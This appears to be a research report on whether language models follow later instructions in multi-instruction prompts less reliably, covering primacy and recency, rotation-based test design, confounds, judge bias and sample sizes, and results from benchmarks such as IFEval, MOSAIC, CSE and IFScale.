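# Position effects in multi-instruction prompts: do language models follow later instructions less reliably?

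## What a position effect is and how a model reads instructions

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and people steer it with instructions in plain language. A single request often contains several instructions, and later messages can add more. A position effect is a change in how often the model follows an instruction when the instruction's place among the others changes but its content and the number of instructions stay the same. In experiments, some models follow early instructions more reliably, others follow late ones more reliably, and in some tests order makes almost no difference.

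The following prompt holds five instructions that a reader or a short program can check:

> Write a short article about tidal power for a school newsletter.
> 1. Use exactly three paragraphs.
> 2. Include the word "estuary".
> 3. Do not use any digits.
> 4. Keep every sentence under 20 words.
> 5. End with a question.

An instruction (or "constraint") here is a requirement that an answer either meets or fails. In single-turn generation, the model gets the whole prompt in one message and answers once.

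The user can also give the same five instructions one at a time, which is called multi-turn editing. The first message asks for an article on tidal power in exactly three paragraphs. The next four messages each add one requirement: the word "estuary", no digits, a limit on sentence length, and a closing question. The model revises the article after each of these messages. The final article has to meet the same five requirements as before, but any revision may have broken one that an earlier version met.

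### From messages to one sequence of tokens

Models work on tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, describes tokens as units such as a word or a piece of a word. The prompt above is roughly 60 tokens long.

A chat consists of messages, each with a role. A system message gives standing instructions and usually comes first. User messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. A turn is one user message and its reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that the software joins these messages into a single sequence of tokens before the model reads them. For most models, it also inserts special markers that show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. It usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's message, and the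 model's answer begins there.

The model then produces the answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process with the longer sequence. At each step, it uses an operation called attention to weight earlier tokens. For the article to end with a question, attention has to carry information from the words "End with a question" to the computation of the last sentence. The model's architecture and training might make the weights depend on where those words appear.

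The context window is all the text that the model can draw on while it writes, including the answer so far. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, explains that the input for each turn contains the whole earlier conversation plus the new message. In the editing version of the example, the input for the fifth turn therefore holds five user messages and four earlier articles. Recent Claude models by default also keep the reasoning they wrote in earlier turns, which lengthens the sequence. Their windows hold up to a million tokens, though Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

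When a chat outgrows the model's context window, some applications drop the oldest messages and others replace them with a summary. A model cannot follow an instruction that the application has removed, so this kind of failure is not evidence of how position affects the instructions still in the window.

### Three meanings of "position"

Rank is an instruction's place in a list. Distance is the number of tokens between the instruction and the start of the answer. Turn is the point in the conversation at which the user introduced the instruction. In a short numbered list, instructions that come later have a shorter distance to the answer. Small changes to the example break this relationship, as the instruction "Use exactly three paragraphs" shows. The figures assume drafts of about 250 tokens each.

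| Arrangement | Rank in list | Distance in tokens | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five in one prompt | 1 | about 40 | 1 |
| The same prompt with a 3,000-word background article pasted below the list | 1 | about 4,000 | 1 |
| One instruction per turn, this one first | no list | over 1,000 | 1 |
| One instruction per turn, this one last | no list | a few | 5 |
| One instruction per turn, this one first; the fifth message restates all five in reverse order | 5 | a few, from the nearest copy | 1 |

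An experiment that shuffles a short list of instructions changes their rank, but it changes their distance from the answer by a few dozen tokens at most. Its result may not carry over to a conversation where a thousand tokens of old drafts separate an instruction from the answer. In this report, "position" on its own means rank for a single prompt and turn for a conversation.

The distance between an instruction and the text being generated also grows as the model writes. "End with a question" is closest to the start of the answer, but it doesn't apply until the last sentence, about 250 tokens later. The limit on sentence length applies from the first sentence onward.

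Order can also matter by design. Under OpenAI's rules, system messages outrank user messages regardless of order, but when instructions in messages of equal rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. The five instructions in the example are compatible, so these rules don't favor any of them.

### Primacy, recency and the U-shaped curve

Primacy means that a model follows earlier instructions more often than later ones, and recency means the reverse. When a model handles material at the start and end better than material in the middle, a plot of success against position is U-shaped. Language model researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle". Another common term is "position bias", and *Unpacking the bias of large language models* from MIT News uses it for the tendency to overemphasise the beginning or end of a document or conversation.

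The terms "primacy" and "recency" come from research on human memory. In a free-recall experiment, people see a list of words one at a time and then name as many as they can, in any order. They tend to recall the first and last words best, a U-shaped pattern that psychologists call the serial-position curve. *RECAPP-XPR* (Cortis Mack, Harding and colleagues, 2018) reports figures from an earlier study in which 40 people received eight words on their phones, one per hour. On the first day, recall was 89% for word one, 46% for word five and 68% for word eight. The last word's advantage was not statistically significant in that small group, but the two larger experiments of 2018 found significant advantages at both ends of the list.

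One family of theories explains the two ends of the human curve separately. These theories hold that people remember the first words better because they silently repeat them more often, and the last words because they are still in a short-term store when recall begins. Fifteen to thirty seconds of a distracting task removes the advantage for the last words, as expected if they were in such a store. Yet people also show a recency effect for events days or weeks apart, such as parking the car, which a short-term store could not hold. Some psychologists have therefore added a long-term mechanism, while others have abandoned the division into two stores.

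Guo and Vosoughi (2024), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, applied the terms primacy and recency to language models, testing 13 models on eight tasks. In five tasks the model had to choose the right label for a text from a shuffled list, and in three it had to summarise a shuffled set of news articles. For the label tasks, they defined primacy as more than 40% of a model's choices falling in the first third of the list, and recency as the same share falling in the last third. For the summaries, they applied a similar threshold to how closely the summary matched each article. Primacy appeared in 73 of the 104 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 showed an effect in all three summary tasks but in none of the label tasks. Some Llama 2 models favoured the middle of the list in one task, which studies of human memory seldom report.

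None of these tasks tests whether a model follows instructions. Choosing one label excludes the others, but a model can meet all five requirements of the tidal-power prompt at once. The study is therefore better evidence that order can affect a model's output than that models follow the fifth rule in a list less reliably.

The size of an effect can also vary widely within one model. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured primacy in Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions that varied the prompt's wording and layout. The effect was 0.17 nats (a logarithmic unit) in one condition, where 10 of 13 test items showed it, and 0.88 nats in another, where all 13 did.

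The human and machine curves look alike, but this does not show that they share a mechanism. A model still has the whole list in its context when it writes, so it does not have to retain the instructions over a delay, and nothing evident in how it processes the prompt corresponds to silent repetition. Different mechanisms can also produce the same curve. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found both effects in a model that has no attention and instead carries a running internal state that fades with each new token. The fading accounts for the recency effect, and a particular set of channels in the state accounts for the primacy effect, which shrank when the researchers disrupted those channels.

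Even in artificial networks, the cause of primacy is unsettled. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which works strictly from left to right, recalled the start of the list almost perfectly. T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, showed no primacy. The paper concluded that primacy may stem largely from left-to-right design. But Guo and Vosoughi had found primacy in one version of T5 on all eight of their tasks, so the explanation does not fully carry over from recalling words to choosing labels.

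*Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory* supports a closer comparison with people. It reports that networks optimised for free recall learn to start at the beginning of the list and move forward because this yields good recall, and suggests that human primacy may serve the same purpose. But those networks were trained to recall word lists, which is very different from following an instruction such as writing three paragraphs without digits. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that many models diverged from human behaviour when making judgments based on a series of pieces of evidence. The biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. This seems at odds with Guo and Vosoughi's remark, added in the 2025 conference version of their study, that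 more accurate models tend to show smaller position effects.

### Two success rates

The per-instruction rate is the share of individual instructions that a model follows. The all-instructions rate is the share of responses that follow every instruction in the prompt. Suppose a model answers the tidal-power prompt twice, and one article meets all five requirements while the other meets three. The per-instruction rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The all-instructions rate is 1 out of 2, or 50%.

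For *m* responses to prompts with *k* instructions each, let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if response *i* meets instruction *j* and 0 if it does not. Then:

- per-instruction rate = (1/*mk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ
- all-instructions rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The product in the second line is zero if any instruction fails, so this rate is much stricter than the other. Suppose a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others. It follows all of five instructions in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of its responses, and all of ten in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. The joint rate falls by well over half between one instruction and ten, even though the model follows the tenth instruction as reliably as the first.

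Suppose another model always follows the first five of ten instructions and follows each of the last five 80% of the time. It has a strong position effect, but its per-instruction rate is again 90%, and its all-instructions rate is 0.8⁵ = 33%, almost the same as that of the model with no position effect. Telling the two models apart requires separate figures for each position.

The joint rate depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If a model fails all ten instructions in the same tenth of its responses and follows all ten in the rest, its per-instruction rate and joint rate are both 90%. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, using programs to check each constraint. Across these prompts, Llama 3.1 405B had a per-instruction rate of 46% and a joint rate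 of 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a per-instruction rate of 42% but a joint rate of 39%, because its failures occurred in the same responses far more often.

The average model in that test met a single constraint about 72% of the time. With eight constraints, it met about 41% of them, and it met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Increasing the number of constraints therefore made each one harder to meet. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, also found that ten models did worse as instructions increased, and could predict performance with an error of about 10% from the number of instructions alone.

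Vasileva also shuffled the order of the constraints in each prompt. The correlation between a constraint's position and its success averaged only 0.029 in absolute value, so the joint rate collapsed with little overall tendency for earlier or later instructions to succeed more often. However, this correlation measures a steady rise or fall along the list, and it would also be near zero if success followed a symmetrical U-shaped pattern.

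## How to measure whether position matters

A sound test puts each instruction in every position and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. For the tidal-power prompt, five versions are enough. Each new version moves the top instruction to the bottom of the list.

| Version | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three paragraphs | "estuary" | no digits | short sentences | closing question |
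| B | "estuary" | no digits | short sentences | closing question | three paragraphs |
| C | no digits | short sentences | closing question | three paragraphs | "estuary" |
| D | short sentences | closing question | three paragraphs | "estuary" | no digits |
| E | closing question | three paragraphs | "estuary" | no digits | short sentences |

Every instruction now appears once in every position. The tester collects several answers to each version, scores the five instructions in each answer separately, and calculates a success rate for each position. Every position has held the same five instructions, so if the rates differ by more than chance allows, position is the likely reason. The tester repeats this with many other prompts of the same length and reports the results for each model separately.

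Simple rotation changes each rule's position but mostly keeps the same rules next to each other. The "estuary" rule directly follows the paragraph rule in four of the five versions, so the result may hold only for that pairing. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) used rotation to study models that grade text, and added a reversed copy of each order to vary the neighbours. Random shuffling also varies them if the sample is large.

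The wording of each instruction has to stay fixed when its position in the prompt changes. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested nine models on instructions that require an exact count. Moving the target count later within the instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 percentage points. A tester who adds "Finally" to whichever instruction comes last, or rephrases it to fit, may end up measuring the effect of wording rather than position.

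In a conversation, the tester rotates the turn in which each instruction appears. But in a five-turn conversation, the model revises the article four more times after following a first-turn instruction and not at all after a last-turn one, so it has more chances to break the earlier instruction. Scoring the article after every turn, as well as at the end, shows whether the model ignored an instruction from the start or broke it later.

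### Four confounds

Some instructions are much harder than others. Across all list lengths in Vasileva's test, models obeyed a ban on digits in 83% of checks but produced the required number of paragraphs in only 40%. If a prompt always put the ban first and the paragraph count last, success would fall by 43 percentage points from first to last even if position had no effect. Rotating the order removes this problem because each instruction then appears equally often in every position.

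List length can produce a similar illusion. Suppose a model follows 95% of the instructions in 10-item lists and 85% of those in 20-item lists, regardless of position. A researcher tests equal numbers of both lists and pools the results:

| Positions | 10-item lists | 20-item lists | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 11–20 | none | 85% | 85% |

The pooled column shows a 5-point advantage for early instructions, although neither kind of list has one. It appears because the later positions exist only in the long lists, where the model does worse on everything. The same problem can affect real studies. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested lists of 1 to 20 instructions and calculated the compliance rate for each position from every list long enough to contain it. If compliance fell by one point with each added instruction,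 from 95% for one instruction to 76% for 20, this method would give 85.5% for position 1 and 76% for position 20 even if position had no effect. Comparing positions only within lists of the same length avoids the problem.

A single correlation between position and success, such as Vasileva's, can miss a U-shaped curve. If the success rates for five positions are 90%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the linear and rank correlations are both zero, although the model does 20 percentage points worse in the middle than at either end.

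Correlations with pass-or-fail results also look small when the effect is large. For a steady trend along a list of *k* instructions, the change from first to last is roughly:

change = *r* × (*s*ᵧ / *s*ₓ) × (*k* − 1)

Here *r* is the correlation, *s*ᵧ is the standard deviation of the results (about 0.5 when half of them are passes) and *s*ₓ is the standard deviation of the positions (1.41 for positions 1 to 5). For five-item lists, Vasileva reported a correlation of −0.073 and said it explains less than 0.5% of the variance. If the calculation used individual passes and failures, that correlation corresponds to a fall of about 10 points from first to fifth place. For eleven-item lists the correlation was +0.043, or a rise of about 6 points. The two effects run in opposite directions, but they are too large to rule out an effect of position at either length.

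A plot of the rate at each position shows the shape and size of an effect. Xu and colleagues tested for an effect formally with the Friedman test, which ranks the positions within each text and measures how closely the rankings agree across texts. It can detect a U-shaped curve as well as a slope. Cochran's Q test is the equivalent for pass-or-fail results.

Averaging over models can also make an effect disappear. If one model falls from 90% to 70% along the list and another rises from 70% to 90%, their average stays at 80%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, measuring how often models abandon an answer when a user challenges it. The researchers gave two small models the same formatting instruction in either the first or the second turn. Putting it in the first turn rather than the second raised the rate of abandoned answers by 14.3 points for Llama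 3.1 8B and lowered it by 7.8 points for the other model. The average is a rise of about 3 points, which describes neither model. However, the 14.3-point rise was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence that the two models differ in direction.

### Checking by program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a short program can check, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. IFBench, a harder benchmark from 2025, has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). IFEval's checking programs make it useful for position research, but it does not itself test position, because each prompt contains only a few instructions and the researchers did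 not rotate them through different positions.

These programs always give the same verdict on the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong. For example, if an email must end with a particular postscript and the model puts it in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break an exact match and the program reports a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "loose" score, which removes the asterisks, the first line or the last line, in every combination, and passes the answer if any version complies. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions by the strict score and 85.4% by the loose one. The loose score can also be wrong, since deleting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

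Vasileva audited an earlier version of her benchmark and found errors in 10.2% of the 55,962 failures its programs reported. Almost two-thirds of the errors came from notes the models added to their answers. For example, a model might write an essay without the letter "j" and then add that it had avoided "j", which broke the rule. In the later version, Vasileva asked models to mark where the answer began and ended, and scored only the text in between.

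Errors by the checking program usually do limited harm to a position test. The program reads only the answer, so it cannot directly treat the first instruction differently from the last. If its error rates are the same at every position, they shrink the measured difference but do not create one. For example, if the program passes 95% of compliant answers and wrongly passes 5% of the others, a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 9. Error rates can differ by position, however, if the model's answers change form with the order of the instructions, for example by adding notes mainly about the last one.

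### Using a language model as judge

A short program cannot tell whether an article follows instructions to sound friendly or support its claims, so researchers often ask another language model, called a judge, to check. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that judges can have systematic biases, such as rating longer answers or models of their own family more highly. It advises researchers to test a judge on the specific task before relying on it.

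*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on answers to 141 prompts with 653 constraints. Human annotators had labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", according to whether the answer met it. The judges agreed with these labels 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. A judge that always replied "yes" would have scored 85%, because 555 of the 653 correct labels were "yes". When the correct label was "partial", most judges replied "yes" more often than "partial".

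Lee and colleagues then altered the judging prompt in ways that should not affect the verdict, by reordering the list of constraints, changing its formatting, or rearranging the sections of the prompt. Between 2.9% and 10.5% of the labels changed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the most stable and Llama 3.2 3B the least. These figures combine all three alterations, so they don't show how much reordering contributed. Of the label changes that affected correctness, 42% to 64% made the label wrong, depending on the judge, and the rest made it right, so the alterations did not consistently make the judges worse. Lee and colleagues did not report whether a judge was stricter with constraints at the end of its list, which would distort a position test.

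Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of order by asking six models to score stories and summaries on four or six criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, and rotating the order of the criteria. The position of a criterion significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. These were ratings of quality, so yes-or-no verdicts on instructions may be affected differently. Still, position can change a judge's scores enough to matter when it works through a list.

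If the judge sees the instructions in the same order as the model it is judging, and is more lenient towards the end of the list, the model will appear to follow late instructions better than it does. The safest remedy is to show the judge the answer with one instruction at a time, without the original list. If that costs too much, the tester can shuffle the judge's list independently of the prompt's. The judge will still make mistakes, but they will no longer correlate with the instructions' positions in the prompt.

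A judge that is generally too lenient raises the success rate at every position by a similar amount, so its leniency has little effect on comparisons between positions, but it still inflates the success rates themselves. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Adding more judges reduces this kind of error, but adding more test items does not.

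### How many checks are needed

A gap of a few points between two positions can easily arise by chance, so the tester should work out the sample size in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models, and it can be adapted to compare two positions:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of checks at each position and *δ* is the gap to detect. The value *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which reports a gap that does not exist one time in twenty. The value *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gap of size *δ* four times out of five. The terms *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the results at the two positions. A pass-or-fail result with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at 80% compliance. To detect a 3-point gap near that level:

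*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Gap to detect | Checks per position |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 250 |
| 5 points | about 1,000 |
| 3 points | about 2,800 |
| 1 point | about 25,000 |

Each answer to a five-item prompt provides one check at every position. A tester could therefore get 2,800 checks per position by running 560 different prompts in five rotations each and collecting one answer per rotation.

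The calculation treats the checks as independent, but the five checks on one answer share the same text, so an answer that the model cuts short may fail several at once. In Vasileva's test, the average correlation between failures of two constraints in the same answer was only 0.067. At that correlation, the 14,000 checks in the example give about as much information about the overall success rate as 11,000 independent ones. If each answer instead passed all five checks or failed all five, they would give only as much as 2,800 independent checks.

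Answers to the same prompt also resemble each other, because they share a topic and a set of instructions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity within such groups. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In a position test, the tester can handle this simply by calculating one gap per prompt, such as the success rate in first place minus the rate in last place over all the prompt's rotations and runs. The tester then calculates the average gap and its standard error from these values. This also removes differences in difficulty between prompts, which can make the test more sensitive.

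Repeated runs are useful because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a compliant answer on one run and a faulty one on the next. But they can't replace new prompts. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

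Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next token, doesn't help either. Suppose a later position lowers the chance of a compliant one-word answer from 90% to 60%. At temperature zero, the model would comply in both positions, and the test would miss the effect for that prompt. Vasileva's test used this setting, so it may have missed some shifts of this kind, although it could have detected others in prompts where compliant and noncompliant answers were almost equally likely.

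The tester also needs enough separate groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and describes benchmarks that draw on only 2 to 10 sources. Running five prompts hundreds of times each would give the tester 2,800 checks per position, but little information about how the model handles a sixth prompt.

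## First versus last in one list of instructions

Among tests that put several instructions in one prompt, some have found that models follow earlier instructions more reliably (primacy), some have found that they follow later ones more reliably (recency), and some have found no effect. The tests differ mainly in the length of the list and the kind of instruction. In lists of about ten varied instructions, order makes little consistent difference. In lists of a few hundred required words, nearly every model tested in 2025 included the early words more often than the late ones.

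### Up to 20 varied instructions

Purpura and colleagues built a benchmark called MOSAIC. Each prompt asks for a marketing email, a product review, an FAQ entry or an internal memo about one of eight products. It also lists 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21, such as keeping paragraphs short, using a given tone or avoiding certain keywords.

The researchers tried every order for lists of up to three constraints and several random orders for longer ones. They kept 4,000 of the resulting 765,472 prompts, or about 200 for each list length. Each constraint appears about equally often at each length. They could not directly control how often each constraint appears in each position, but the sample came out fairly balanced.

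Programs scored the constraints on format, vocabulary and sentence structure. GPT-4o mini judged the others one at a time, so the order of the list could not affect its scores. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the annotators. Both methods gave partial scores and counted half marks or more as a pass, so a partly compliant answer could pass.

Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B followed early constraints more reliably than late ones. Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on late ones. These differences must come almost entirely from 13 of the 21 constraints, because every model followed the other eight at least 97% of the time.

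The evidence for recency is stronger than the evidence for primacy. MOSAIC's position scores pool lists of different lengths, which favours early positions if compliance falls as lists grow. Nearly all the models did clearly worse with more than 15 constraints, and the drop was steeper for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two of the four models with apparent primacy. Some or all of their primacy may come from the pooling. The same bias works against recency, so pooling cannot explain why Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on late constraints.

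Claude's and Gemini's compliance rose sharply at position 19 and fell abruptly at position 20. If these models favoured the last instruction, compliance should have been highest at position 20. Chance may account for part of the drop, because only the 20-item lists have a twentieth position, and with about 200 prompts the success rate there has a standard error of two or three percentage points.

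### Little effect of order in lists of up to 12

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), draws on 36 types of constraint and comprises 369,753 checks on 15 models. Each prompt gives the topic, then the constraints as consecutive plain sentences. Vasileva shuffled the constraints because Zeng and colleagues (2025) had reported that order can change performance by up to 25%, and she wanted to rule out order as the reason models failed some types of constraint more than others.

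The average correlation between position and success is small compared with the effect of adding constraints. If it was calculated from individual passes and failures, it would mean a change in success rate of about 4 percentage points between the first and last items in an eight-item list. Going from one constraint to eight lowered the average success rate by 31 points.

The direction of the correlation varied with list length. Early constraints did better in lists of five and ten, and late ones in lists of three and eleven. The correlation was statistically significant at five of the 11 list lengths, whereas chance alone would usually produce one at most. Order may therefore have had some effect, but all 15 models received the same prompts, and a test that treats their answers as independent will produce too many significant results. It is hard to see why models would favour early instructions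 in a ten-item list and late ones in an eleven-item list.

CSE therefore rules out a strong tendency, shared by most models, to follow constraints more reliably at one end of the list, at least for up to 12 constraints. Compliance could still dip in the middle, which a correlation can miss. Vasileva did not report the result for each model, so opposite tendencies in different models could also have cancelled out.

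A second test partly fills the first of these gaps. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave five open models 538 questions with 2 to 10 instructions each, in shuffled order. They calculated a success rate for every position, which would have revealed a dip in the middle. The models generally followed middle instructions no less reliably than the first or last ones, and there was no consistent relationship between position and success across models. As in CSE, a single model could still have had a position preference that the others did not share.

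### Why longer lists fail without a position effect

Success in CSE fell steadily as lists grew. The average per-instruction rate for *k* constraints was close to:

rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint therefore cut the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to lists of one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Models varied widely. GPT-5.5 followed 98.4% of single constraints, 80.2% of the constraints in eight-item lists and 53.0% of those in twelve-item lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 80.8% of single constraints and 12.1% of those in eight-item lists.

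GPT-5.5, the best model, followed all the instructions less than 50% of the time once there were seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below 50% at three or fewer.

Vasileva attributes this collapse to nearly independent failures accumulating. She measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints, and for more than half of the pairs it was within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule on sentence count and a rule that the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

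The failures are only approximately independent, because small correlations add up over many pairs. GPT-5.5 followed 85.8% of the constraints in six-item lists. If its failures were independent, it would have followed all six in 0.858⁶ = 40% of its answers, but it did so in at least 50%. Failures clustered much more strongly in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose per-instruction and all-instructions rates were almost equal, but this is largely an artefact of scoring. Gemini marked its final answer in the requested way in only 47% of responses. In the rest, the program also scored the model's reasoning text, so many constraints failed together.

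Results on ManyIFEval, the benchmark Harada and colleagues used to test up to ten instructions at once, fit the independent model well. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed 94% of single instructions and 85% of the instructions in ten-item lists. If failures were independent, GPT-4o would follow all ten instructions 0.85¹⁰ = 20% of the time, and the measured rate was 21%. A judge model was much more lenient than the checking programs, passing 66% of ten-instruction answers as fully compliant when the programs passed 21%.

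Another cause, according to Elder and colleagues, is that some instructions are hard to combine even when they do not contradict each other, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. They tested the instructions from each list in pairs and counted how often a model missed at least one of the two. Lists with more of these failures had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.79 for lists of two instructions and −0.37 for lists of ten. However, an instruction that is hard on its own also raises this count, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of combining instructions.

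Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was to have the model write a plan before answering. This made no consistent difference, even though two of the three models wrote a plan every time. The second was to send the answer back to the model to check and revise. This raised the rate at which the model followed all the instructions by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't raise it for Claude Opus 4.7.

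The third remedy generated five answers and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. It raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 points, depending on the model. If the five attempts had been independent, the gain would have been more than 50 points. The five answers almost always differed in wording, but a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. Using this remedy in practice would also require a reliable checker to find the successful answer.

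A larger output budget helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more than any plan did. With no other change, the length at which it failed most lists rose from three items to five. Some of its apparent trouble with longer lists therefore came from running out of tokens.

### Hundreds of required words

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues tested much longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, with one numbered instruction per word. The researchers took the words from US company filings, choosing those that were hardest for a small model to produce. They tested 20 models, three of them at two reasoning settings, on five random lists at each length. A program searched each report for the exact words. If a model refused, wrote an incoherent report or only listed the words,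 the researchers ran the prompt again.

They measured primacy as a ratio:

ratio = error rate in the last third of the list / error rate in the first third

A ratio above 1 means the model missed late words more often than early ones. The ratios were low for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words and then declined, mostly to between 1.0 and 1.5. Jaroslawicz and colleagues concluded that models given too many instructions fail more uniformly, and that putting important instructions first becomes less useful in extremely long lists.

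The direction of the effect is clear for long lists. At 250 words, 21 of the 23 combinations of model and setting had a ratio above 1, and at 500 words all 23 did. For short lists, the ratio is almost useless. At ten words, 15 of the 23 made no errors, so they had no ratio. At 50 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed only one word out of 250, but that single error gave it a ratio of zero, which looks like extreme recency.

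A ratio of error rates also hides the size of the difference between early and late instructions. The published figures allow an estimate of that difference. Suppose that the error rate in the middle third lies midway between the other two. If *E* is the overall error rate and *R* is the ratio, then:

- error rate in the first third = 2*E* / (1 + *R*)
- error rate in the last third = 2*ER* / (1 + *R*)

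For GPT-4.1 with 250 words, *E* is 26.0% and *R* is 1.67. The error rates come to 19.5% for early words and 32.5% for late ones, so the model included 80.5% and 67.5% of them, respectively. The assumption about the middle third matters little here, because the gap would still be between 12 and 14 percentage points if the model handled that third as well as the first or as badly as the last.

The last three columns of the table are this report's own estimates and do not appear in the paper.

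| Model | Words | Overall success | Ratio | First third | Last third | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning) | 250 | 97.8% | 2.33 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 2 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 500 | 62.8% | 1.69 | 72.3% | 53.3% | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 74.0% | 1.67 | 80.5% | 67.5% | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 250 | 44.5% | 2.89 | 71.5% | 17.5% | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 250 | 50.7% | 2.06 | 67.8% | 33.6% | 34 |
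| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | 72.9% | 1.77 | 80.4% | 65.4% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 250 | 80.0% | 0.49 | 73.2% | 86.8% | −14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 500 | 8.5% | 1.17 | 15.7% | 1.3% | 14 |

A falling ratio need not mean that order matters less. For o3, the ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.69 as the list grew from 250 to 500 words, but the estimated gap widened from 2 points to 19. At 250 words, o3 made so few errors that even a large ratio between them changed little. For this model, an important word's position mattered far more in the longer list, contrary to the advice that Jaroslawicz and colleagues drew from the ratios.

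Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio of 1.17 is close to 1, even though the model included, by the estimate, about one in six early words and almost none of the late ones. The ratio cannot rise much when a model misses most of the list, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Under the same assumption about the middle third, the highest possible ratio is 1 / (2*E* − 1), or 1.20 for Haiku, only slightly above its actual ratio.

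The two exceptions were Claude models in reasoning mode. At 250 words, Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 0.95, close to no effect, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 0.49, which corresponds to a 14-point advantage for late words. But Sonnet's ratio was unstable, at 3.33 for 100 words and 1.12 for 500, and each figure comes from only five lists.

A mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, is not enough to produce recency. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and the two Llama 4 models in IFScale all have this design, and all four missed late words more often than early ones at both 250 and 500 words. In MOSAIC, Purpura and colleagues suggested that recency might be related to this design, but they did not test the idea and could not confirm the design of all three models that showed recency.

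### Short lists of required words

Primacy can also appear in short lists of words, at least in older models. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write a sentence containing between 3 and 20 given words. They used 100 sets of words for each length, shuffled the order and ran the experiment 20 times. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B included early words more often, but Llama 2 7B included late words more often.

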